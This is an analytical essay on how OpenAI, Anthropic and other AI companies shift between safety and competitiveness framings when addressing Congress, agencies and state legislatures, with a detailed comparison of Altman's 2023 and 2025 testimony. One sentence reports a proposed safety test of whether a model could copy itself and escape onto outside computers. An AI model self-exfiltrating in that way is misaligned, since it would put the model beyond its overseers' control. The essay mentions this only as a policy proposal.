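# How AI companies shift between safety and competitiveness framings in legislative testimony

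## The two framings and where companies use them

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also try to influence the laws that govern it. In the United States, the most prominent are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), its rival Anthropic, and the older technology companies Google, Meta and Microsoft. They build frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their executives testify before Congress, and their policy staff lobby in private and write to federal agencies and state legislators.

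In these settings, the companies have sometimes described AI as dangerous and asked governments for rules. At other times they have described it as a race, usually against China, and warned that rules could mean losing it. A suspicious interpretation is that companies support regulation only until someone drafts it. A more charitable one is that the proposed rules also changed, and a company can sincerely want one rule and reject another.

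### What counts as a framing

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy (the full passage is on a Willamette University teaching page, *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). A text need not contain all four parts. Entman's example was American news during the Cold War. Reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and atheistic aggression as the wrong, which made American support for the other side the obvious remedy.

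A speaker can frame an issue without saying anything false, so a change of framing is not in itself evidence of dishonesty. A framing also differs from a policy position, since people who agree about the problem often want different remedies.

A safety framing presents AI chiefly as a source of harms that companies or governments must prevent. In the best-known example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical to mitigate the risks". Here the problem is harm, the cause is a powerful technology without adequate law, and the remedy is government action. Altman also praised the technology's potential to solve humanity's biggest problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). Almost every company statement contains elements of both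 framings, so the classification depends on which one the main argument relies on.

A competitiveness framing presents AI chiefly as a contest over innovation, growth or the lead over China, which the US could lose because of regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. In this request, the problem is falling behind, the cause is state legislation, and the remedy is to override it.

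Some statements combine the two framings, arguing that safety depends on the lead in AI or that the lead depends on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand the technology's power "to adversaries who do not share our values". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, cites the line as an example of a framing that "encourages acceleration rather than regulation". That seems too quick, because the same framing can also support a binding rule. In its 2025 letter to the White House, which Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka quote in *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". It also argued that if evidence emerged of critical national security risks, the law should require developers to test for them.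 Anyone classifying these statements therefore has to record the proposed remedy separately.

### The rules in dispute

"Regulation" covers measures that have little in common. The most demanding is pre-release approval, which bars a company from releasing a model until a public authority allows it, much as a drug company needs a licence to sell a new medicine. Lighter rules require a company to publish a safety plan, report accidents or admit an outside auditor. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose an intermediate design, a licence that rests on independent audits and takes effect automatically if the government does not act within a set time, as in American merger review.

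A company can therefore support audits and oppose approval requirements without contradicting itself, and some alleged reversals are just this combination of positions. Altman's testimony is harder to reconcile. He suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023 and called approval requirements "disastrous" there in 2025.

Any such rule must also define which models it covers, even though a model that leads the field one year is ordinary two years later. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both used computing power as a marker, which Beier and MacCarthy criticise as arbitrary because it does not measure risk.

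Preemption means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked for policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. The complaint about a patchwork could support either a bill that replaces the state laws with a national standard or one that cancels them and puts nothing in their place. Beier and MacCarthy would have federal law override state law only on biological weapons and cybersecurity, leaving the states their authority over consumer protection, privacy and liability.

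Both framings raise the worry of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns its regulation from the public interest to its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought that an industry normally acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". Safety arguments might produce licences that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot, while competitiveness arguments might produce no rules at all.

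Capture is hard to prove. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured anyone. Even trained readers disagree about which mechanisms of capture they see in a text. Birhane, Angius and colleagues labelled 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), with two annotators reading each one. Before conferring, the annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35.

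### Where the companies make their case

Five channels supply most of the public record.

| Channel | Who invites it | Who reads it | Penalty for a falsehood | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared statement to Congress | The committee holding the hearing | Members, their staff, reporters | Perjury law if the witness took an oath; the federal false-statements law if the hearing counts as an investigation or review | Normally the full text, on the committee's website |
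| Answers under questioning | The same committee, whose members choose the questions | The same people, and anyone watching | As for the prepared statement | Video at once, unofficial transcripts within hours, the official record much later |
| Comment letter to an agency | A federal agency, which invites everybody | Agency officials and other interested groups | The federal false-statements law | Usually the full text, sometimes after a delay |
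| Letter on a state bill | Often nobody in particular | The bill's author, committee staff, the governor | State law, which varies | The full text if the state or the company posts it; otherwise perhaps only the company's name in a list of supporters or opponents |
| Lobbying disclosure | Nobody; federal law requires it | Journalists, researchers, rivals | A civil fine of up to $200,000; up to five years in prison for a corrupt violation | Spending, issues, bills and lobbyists' names |

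The penalties apply only to knowing falsehoods about matters of fact, so they are less useful to a reader of company statements than they look. An executive who tells a committee that the company tests every model before release, knowing it does not, may have broken the law. Prosecutors can do nothing about a prediction that a bill will hand the lead to China, or that unregulated AI will cause a catastrophe. Most framing consists of forecasts and emphasis. Economists would call it cheap talk, because it carries no penalty and so sincere and insincere speakers can both use it. An oath is therefore a reason to trust a witness's account of what the company has done, but hardly any reason to trust the company's choice of framing.

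Companies have more control over the subject in prepared statements than under questioning. Their lawyers and policy staff can plan every line of a statement, but a senator's question partly determines how the witness frames the answer. Senators also adopt companies' claims. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, noticed that they repeated industry claims without the qualifications. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

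Researchers using these texts also need to check which version they have. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), published on the day of Altman's first hearing, was produced in a rush and includes a note advising readers to check quotations against the video. OpenAI's web copy of Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) lists June 22 as the submission date, five weeks after the hearing.

In a comment letter, the company again controls its text, but the agency sets the question. Tran and colleagues explain that under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency proposing a rule must invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for views before proposing anything, as the White House did in February 2025 for its AI Action Plan. According to TechTarget, it wanted priority actions that would support American dominance in AI without excessive regulation.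 OpenAI (2025) opened its reply with President Trump's policy of "global dominance" in AI. A competitiveness framing in such a reply is weak evidence of what a company believes, since the request already used that framing. It is still some evidence, because companies could also argue for safety measures, as Anthropic did when it used part of its reply to call for mandatory tests.

The government can also be slow to publish replies. In late March 2025, it had more than 8,000 and had released none, according to Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025). It published 10,068 on April 24. For their wider study of federal AI policy, Tran and colleagues had to file a freedom-of-information request to get 146 comments that agencies had not published.

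A letter on a state bill comes closest to tying a framing to a particular rule, because the bill's text already exists and the company has to support it, oppose it or ask for amendments. The record is incomplete, though, because states publish letters unevenly and a company that prefers to stay out of sight can let a trade association write for it.

Lobbying disclosures contain no framing. Federal law requires quarterly reports on lobbying above a threshold, which *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives as $16,000 a quarter for in-house lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. A report lists the bill and the amount of money but need not state which side the company took or what its lobbyists argued. The reports are useful for comparison because they can show that a company spent money on a bill it kept quiet about in public.

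### A pattern to test

Accounts of this shift usually go year by year. Congress paid modest attention to AI from 2019 to 2022. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the Congress of 2019 and 2020 the most AI-focused up to that point, with 173 bills that addressed or mentioned AI, but the subject rarely made national news. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 executives asked Congress for rules. In 2024 the argument moved to the states, especially California, where a safety bill, SB 1047, divided the industry before the governor vetoed it. By 2025 more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures, and the companies talked about China and preemption. Calls for binding rules returned in 2026. Beier and MacCarthy report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois law requiring annual outside audits of large models, and they see industry support forming for a federal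 scheme.

This is a hypothesis, and exceptions are easy to find. The competitiveness framing was already in use in 2023, when William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA urged senators, in testimony that Leach quotes, to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead". It was still in use in March 2026, when *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that an executive of the AI company Scale AI had told a House subcommittee what "winning" against China would require. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in August the White House and the companies were discussing a framework for testing frontier models that was still voluntary.

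Between Altman's plea of 2023 and OpenAI's letter of 2025, the administration changed, the channel changed from a hearing to a comment letter, and the rules under discussion changed from a possible federal regime to actual state laws. Comparing the two quotations cannot show which of these changes produced the contrast between them.

This raises three questions. Do companies emphasize safety when regulation is distant or welcome to them, and competitiveness when it is near and unwelcome? How far can lawmakers believe the safety statements? And what do the answers mean for industry-led governance, in which companies write or run most of the rules, standards and checks that apply to them?

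No published study appears to have coded company statements across every channel from 2019 to 2026. Leach's study comes closest for testimony, but it covers only six hearings of one Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, so it misses the supposed turn of 2025. Carvão and colleagues classified all the Action Plan comments, but those answer a single question from one administration. Tran and colleagues covered 40 requests for comment from ten agencies, but they coded the evidence that commenters cited. Birhane and colleagues used news reports. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers 33 parliaments, but the speakers are legislators.

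Two studies track what the industry has said over time outside the legislature. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analyzes 454 documents that OpenAI published on its website or as research papers. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that AI executives wrote from 2017 to 2025. Faith in technology as the answer to social problems generally increased after ChatGPT's launch, while the executives' views also diverged. The increase is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which the launch began a period of pleas for regulation. Perhaps executives were writing optimistic essays for the public while asking senators for rules. Fourteen texts are too few to settle the question, and neither study compared what one company said about the same rule in two channels.

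## Why a company's framing might change

At least five things could explain a change like OpenAI's between 2023 and 2025. Several can be true at once, and most apply as easily to an honest company as to a cynical one.

### Five explanations

A company may have changed its mind. Its staff might have found a model less dangerous than they feared, or watched Chinese laboratories catch up faster than they expected. If so, the change should appear wherever the company speaks, including research posts and customer letters, and it should follow an event that can be dated. Rivals that saw the same evidence should have changed their framing too, at least slightly.

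A less flattering possibility is that the company objects to any rule that would bind it. Calling for regulation in general commits it to very little, whereas a bill with fines and deadlines would change how it works. On this account, the company talks about safety while a rule is hypothetical, voluntary or aimed at others, and about innovation or China once a vote approaches. But some bills really are badly drafted. A company that objects only to the drafting should be willing to propose substitute text of similar strength, so researchers should look for that text as well as counting letters of opposition.

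Lobbyists also adapt to whoever governs. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drew on experience in several American administrations and concluded that the public-interest arguments that win can vary dramatically between administrations. A company with the same goal throughout might have argued for it in terms of safety under President Biden and American leadership under President Trump. If this explanation is right, most of the industry should have changed its language around January 2025, whatever bill was pending, but kept the safety language where Democrats still govern, as in California.

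The fourth explanation has a longer history in economics. In the late 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The AI version is that safety rules have fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than new ones. Vipra and Korinek warned of this in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), after the heads of Google and OpenAI asked for more regulation. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion and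 half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million.

Bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), pointed out that they would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it. One of his examples is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal celebrated this requirement. Yandle recommended looking for clues such as exemptions for existing producers, stricter limits for newcomers and rules that prescribe a particular technology. In AI, a company with this motive should favour rules that spare models already on the market or that turn its own testing methods into the standard. A large company's support for a rule that covers only the largest developers counts against this explanation,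 although the company might still expect the rule to hurt a rival more.

The rival could also be Chinese, in which case the natural argument is competitiveness. So this explanation predicts that the company will use whichever framing supports a rule that burdens its competitors.

The last explanation is that the committee's choice of witnesses changes while the company stays the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *House Committee Hearings*, committees sometimes try to represent all reasonable points of view and sometimes invite only particular ones. The minority party usually negotiates informally for some witnesses. House rules also let it call witnesses on at least one hearing day, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) found that members had rarely forced an extra day this way. Party control should therefore affect who testifies, and there is some evidence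 that it does. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You examined data on 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and found that the mix of witnesses varied over time and between committees. In their book *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), they argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information that legislators collect.

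The average framing of testimony can change even if no company changes its own, because different companies may testify. For example, a committee might hear mostly from safety-minded companies in one Congress and from competition-minded companies in the next. Only comparing the same company over time avoids this problem. Even then, a company's framing may vary with the committee's questions, since a foreign affairs committee will ask about China and a consumer protection committee will ask about harm. This effect should be largest in answers to questions and smallest in documents that the company published unprompted.

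### Observations that would separate them

| What a researcher might find | What it favours | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a safety framing with one audience and a competitiveness framing with another in the same month | Adapting to the audience, whether a party or a committee | The audiences may have been considering different rules |
| The framing changes in every channel soon after a new finding, with no bill pending | Changed beliefs | The company may decide which findings to publish, and when |
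| Objections stop once an amendment exempts the company | Avoiding a rule that binds it | The amendment may also have repaired a real flaw |
| The company supports a rule with an exemption for its existing models | Burdening rivals | Old models may be less dangerous |
| The prepared statement keeps the old framing, but the answers to questions use the new one | The committee's choice of questions | A practised witness can steer an answer |
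| The company supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals | Real concern about safety, and neither avoidance nor burdening rivals | The company may know that the bill will fail, or fear a harsher one |

Comparing what a company tells different audiences in the same month is probably the most useful approach, because a company's beliefs and strategy rarely change much in a few weeks. If a company tells the White House that rules threaten American leadership and tells a state legislature that the same kind of rule is necessary, new evidence is unlikely to explain the difference. Some difference in emphasis between audiences is ordinary, though.

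The last row needs the most care. Companies often endorse bills for tactical reasons, and a company gives up nothing by supporting a bill that everybody expects to fail.

### How lobbyists choose frames

Political scientists have studied this kind of adaptation mostly in the European Union, where the European Commission drafts the laws and publishes many of the comments it receives. In *Framing in context*, Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015) classified the frames of more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 policy debates on proposals the Commission adopted between 2008 and 2010. They tested whether a group's choice of frame depended on the kind of group and on the Commission department drafting the proposal. They expected firms to have the most freedom in choosing frames, because a firm has no members to please.

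Framing clearly varied with the kind of group. Campaigning groups used environmental and human rights frames far more than firms or associations representing an economic sector did. Those associations used economic frames the most, and firms used them much less often. Klüver and colleagues found weaker evidence that groups tailored their frames to the department in charge. Groups argued from public goods such as the environment or human rights much more often when that department was one like Environment or Justice, but the full analysis showed no systematic link between the department and economic frames.

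This is fairly weak evidence that lobbyists adapt to their audience. The study compared different groups before different departments instead of following one group from department to department. A proposal from the environment department is also more likely to be about the environment. Mahoney's earlier interviews, which the article cites, address the question more directly. About a third of the interest groups she interviewed adapted their framing to the context of the debate, and two-thirds generally kept the same one. Lobbyists may underreport doing this, but if those proportions are roughly right, changing the framing for each audience is common, though most groups don't do it.

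It is not unusual for a company to argue from the public good. Ihlen, Raknes and colleagues (2018) traced how businesses in four European cases linked their private interest to the public interest.

A company might also change its framing to match its allies. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, coded newspaper coverage of 50 issues in five European countries, involving more than 600 businesses, unions and campaign groups. A lobbyist's own frame did not significantly predict whether it got what it wanted, but the frame shared by everyone on its side did. As a side's framing went from the least to the most unified, the predicted chance of success rose from 26% to 65%. These are correlations, and a side with a strong case may find it easier to agree on an argument. Still, they give a company a reason to adopt the industry's current message whatever its own staff think.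 If several companies did this at once, it would look from outside as if they had all changed their beliefs.

Publicity also matters. Boräng and Naurin (2015) used 144 interviews with Commission officials and lobbyists on 55 proposals to measure how often the two sides saw an issue in the same terms. Business lobbyists matched officials more closely as media coverage increased, and campaigning groups did so as more interests joined the debate. A match does not show who persuaded whom, because an official who already worried about competitiveness would also match a company that talked about it.

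### Cheap talk

If all five explanations are possible, lawmakers have to judge how much to infer from what a company says. Game theory has a standard answer for the hardest case, in which making a statement has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check whether it is true.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, after which the receiver makes a decision that affects both. If their interests differ somewhat, complete honesty breaks down, because a receiver who believed every word would tempt the sender to exaggerate. The sender can still credibly report a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges become finer as their interests become more similar.

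Wolitzky (2024) teaches a version with easy arithmetic in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT. The numbers and the application to AI here are illustrative. Suppose the right amount of freedom from regulation for a technology is between 0 and 1, all amounts are equally likely, and only the company knows the right one. Lawmakers want to grant exactly that amount, and the company always wants 0.1 more.

The company can then credibly say, at most, whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. Lawmakers respond with the middle of the stated range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A company for which exactly 0.3 is right would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies below 0.3 prefer the first response and companies above it prefer the second, so they tell the truth too. If the company wanted 0.25 more than the right amount, instead of 0.1 more, no statement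 would be credible and lawmakers should ignore them all.

A statement against the company's interest is more informative because it covers a narrower range of possibilities. This is a reason to take an admission of danger more seriously than a reassurance, but it assumes that the company always wants more freedom. If the company expects strict licences to keep out its rivals, the admission becomes the self-serving statement. A lawmaker therefore has to know whether the company is acting as Yandle's Baptist, who supports regulation on moral grounds, or his bootlegger, who profits from it.

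A second audience can make a speaker more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants lenders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither would believe the firm in private, but in public its incentives to overstate and understate its wealth may cancel out. An AI company might likewise want investors to think its models are powerful and lawmakers to think they are harmless, which would make an open hearing more credible than a private meeting. A second audience can also prevent honest communication that would have happened in private. The paper suggests that summit meetings held entirely in public might produce only posturing.

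Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from talk in which lying has no consequences to verifiable disclosure. Testimony falls between the two because witnesses can face penalties for knowingly making false statements of fact. Companies that expect to testify every year also risk damaging their reputations.

### Costly signals

The usual remedy is to look for acts that an insincere speaker would not find worthwhile. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed this idea for employers who cannot observe applicants' ability. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. More productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1,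 while less productive workers do not because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Education then identifies the more productive workers even if it taught them nothing.

The signal works because it is harder for one group to send than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. A company's donation to safety research may therefore be a poor signal, however large, because it costs a sincere company as much as an insincere one. A binding outside audit is a better signal because it costs little extra for a company that already tests its models carefully and a great deal for one that does not.

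The relevant cost is also net of any benefit, so a company that endorses an expensive rule sacrifices nothing if it expects to recover the expense when the rule removes its competitors. A signal of one quality may also not be evidence of another, as Spence observed of different kinds of ability. For example, accepting audits for biological weapons risks doesn't show that a company cares about fraud or discrimination.

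### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. Safety language helps both kinds of company, so sincere ones use it 90% of the time and insincere ones 80%. But 70% of sincere companies and only 10% of insincere ones take some burdensome step, such as supporting a binding audit.

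Among 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies, 90 of the sincere ones and 80 of the insincere ones would use safety language. An observer who hears it should therefore put the chance that the company is sincere at 90 out of 170, or about 53%. The costly act would come from 70 sincere companies and 10 insincere ones, so an observer who sees it should put that chance at 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

| What the observer sees | Rate among sincere companies | Rate among insincere companies | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% |
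|---|---|---|---|
| Safety language | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No safety language | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| The costly act | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
| No costly act | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| A move from safety to competitiveness | 50% | 60% | 45% |

In this example, the observer learns more when a company doesn't mention safety than when it does, because almost every company mentions it. It would take 17 independent safety statements to shift the observer's belief as much as the single costly act. A company's statements aren't independent when the same policy staff write them, so repeating them adds less.

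The rates in the last row, which covers the shift itself, are guesses. They are set fairly close together because a badly drafted bill, a new administration or new evidence can lead even a sincere company to change its framing. An insincere company has all of these reasons to shift and a few others. A critic who treats the shift as proof of bad faith is assuming that sincere companies hardly ever shift, and would need to show that.

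Consistent framing doesn't prove good faith either. A company that expects licences to protect its market position has good reason to give both parties the same warnings about danger year after year.

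## What company witnesses told Congress, 2019 to 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate committee in May 2023 and again in May 2025. Testimony is the only channel where the same executive spoke before and after the supposed shift, so a change of witnesses can't explain it. News accounts usually compare a sentence or two from each hearing, so it helps to read the senators' questions and the rest of his answers.

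### Before ChatGPT

Jack Clark spoke for OpenAI at House hearings in 2018 and 2019. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) concentrated on ethics, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress, and presented these as areas where success would help the United States. In June 2019 the House intelligence committee asked him about "deep fakes", which are convincing fabricated images, video or audio of real people. In his *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* for that hearing, Clark (2019) treated them as a national security threat but proposed mild remedies: detection tools, research money, public education and publication norms for researchers.

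Thirteen days later, Clark spoke to the House science committee about the social and ethical implications of AI. The committee also heard from Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

These were safety framings, but the committees had chosen harm as the subject. In September 2022 Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on American leadership in computing. He argued for publicly funded computing power for university researchers and for more government capacity to measure AI systems, neither of which would have cost Anthropic much. Company witnesses were therefore already linking safety work to national leadership before ChatGPT came out.

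### Altman in May 2023

Altman first appeared before the Senate on May 16, 2023, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, introduced the hearing as one of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

In his opening statement, Altman said that the government "might consider" requiring licences and tests for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. He also said that American leadership was critical because powerful AI should reflect democratic values. The statement included some competitiveness framing, but the rule he suggested was about safety.

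Altman became firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, and he agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away. John Kennedy, also a Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would first create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He would then set safety standards, including specific tests that a model had to pass before deployment. One would test whether the model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, independent experts would audit whether the model complied.

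Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told her he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that match people across many fields, and not for what models could do at the time. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the systems it covered. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for less capable models from startups, open-source projects and individual researchers.

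Altman raised competitiveness when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency. The first he named was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The second was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that he wanted licences in order to keep newcomers out. But when Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power, Altman saw a danger in having few companies at the frontier and also a benefit, because governments would have fewer to watch.

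Altman also rejected the six-month pause in training more powerful models that an open letter had demanded that spring. He proposed instead that models meet safety standards "before training". Taken literally, this is an earlier checkpoint than approval before release. Blumenthal also opposed a pause, arguing that adversaries would keep going, so companies were not the only ones to cite foreign rivals.

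Altman was vaguer about lawsuits, which don't require a new agency. Graham asked whether somebody harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company under existing law. Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise, but that companies needed clear responsibility. When Josh Hawley suggested a federal right to sue, Altman seemed to think people could already do so, though he welcomed clearer laws. These answers give some support to the suspicion that OpenAI preferred distant rules to immediate ones, but an executive who isn't a lawyer might have given them in good faith.

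Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells AI to businesses, asked the subcommittee for more limited regulation that would cover risky uses of AI but not the technology itself. She said this was not a new position for IBM. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." But when Booker asked if she could imagine the need for a nimble agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes."

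Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Blumenthal closed the hearing by mentioning industries that claim to favour rules, "but not those rules", although he believed these witnesses were sincere. Nobody could yet test that belief, because there was no licensing bill for the companies to support or oppose.

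### Other company witnesses in 2023 and 2024

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the clearest early example of the combined framing when he testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and argued that new and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted the government to fund the science of testing and to secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, partly to keep them from adversaries. He cited the American lead as a reason not to stop development, warning that a pause would hand the technology to hostile states, but he still asked for binding tests.

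In September 2023 the subcommittee heard Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia. Blumenthal and Hawley had just published a legislative outline that included licences for the most advanced general-purpose models. Smith supported it and also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Dally emphasized that no country controls a chokepoint in AI, because developers abroad have alternatives to American chips. He also emphasized that safety measures would need international cooperation to work.

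The two men's businesses might explain their difference, since both spoke on the same day to the same audience about the same outline. Nvidia sells chips to developers all over the world, and Microsoft was better placed than most companies to obtain a licence. The men may also simply have disagreed about the risks.

No current company representative testified at the subcommittee's September 2024 hearing on insiders' perspectives. Hendrix lists a former Google researcher, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff and two witnesses from universities, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The hearing is therefore not evidence that any company changed its position.

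### Altman in May 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee framed the next hearing in advance, announcing in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that it would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could accelerate innovation and secure American dominance. Chairman Ted Cruz opened by contrasting the light regulation of the early internet with Europe's approach, and he called it foolish of many in the industry to have supported testing regimes and guidance documents. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

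The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) includes both Altman's written statement and his spoken remarks, in which he said Cruz had inspired him to depart from the script. In the written statement, he said that AGI had to be safe to reach its full potential, that its capabilities would create new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. He asked for no new safety rule. Most of the statement was about the benefits of AI and the infrastructure it needed, and he wanted an American-led version "built on democratic values" to prevail over an authoritarian one.

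Altman left out the safety passage when he delivered his opening remarks. He talked about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, praised American innovation and said that he did not want to live in Europe either. A study that used only the written statements would therefore find more safety framing than the senators heard in those remarks.

Senator Cruz later criticised California's SB 1047 as a sort of "DMV for AI model registration" and asked Altman how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Most of his explanation was about other matters, such as rules on training data and the need to build infrastructure and make chips in the United States. He also said that he was nervous about setting standards too early, and that a government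 body could adopt them once the industry had worked out what they should be.

Few company witnesses would endorse a process that the questioner had already called heavy-handed. Cruz also described the law imprecisely, since neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 1047 required developers of general-purpose models to get government permission before releasing them. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) condensed the exchange to Altman calling prior government approval "disastrous". This is a fair summary of his answer, but it omits the adjectives in Cruz's question.

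Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said he didn't think anybody, even on his own side, was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but that it could easily go too far. He had already told Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense to him, and Tim Sheehy that some guardrails were needed. He had rejected only the strictest kind of rule, which, if Schatz was right, no senator at the hearing was proposing.

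Senators also sent written questions after the hearing, which gave OpenAI time to draft its replies. Safety is much more prominent in the replies than it was at the hearing. In one of them, Altman praised OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, as a "voluntary partnership" that could protect national security and strengthen competitiveness.

Some of Altman's replies are evasive. When senators asked about public standards, he mostly described company practice. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden and those it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Altman replied that the company remained committed to the Seoul promises, but on the Biden ones he said only that it continued to prioritize safe, secure and transparent development. When Edward Markey asked whether society needed guardrails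 against harmful uses, Altman said yes and referred to OpenAI's own usage policies. Jacky Rosen asked if voluntary cybersecurity standards would help establish trust, and Altman described what OpenAI was already doing.

### How far the two positions conflict

| | May 16, 2023 | May 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised approval | Altman, in his opening statement | Cruz, in a question |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold, more capable than the models of the day | "AI", with no threshold |
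| Kind of approval | A licence that a new agency could revoke, with tests before deployment | A "heavy handed" prior approval process, which Cruz associated with the EU |
| Who works out the standards | Government, with independent experts auditing compliance | Industry first, after which government may adopt them |
| Smaller developers | Lighter rules | Absent from the exchange with Cruz |
| China | A peril that an agency should avoid | The reason for the hearing |

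Cruz described a broader and cruder approval system than the one Altman had suggested, and the two would not cover the same models. Someone could consistently want licences for a few extremely capable models and expect a general approval system to be a disaster.

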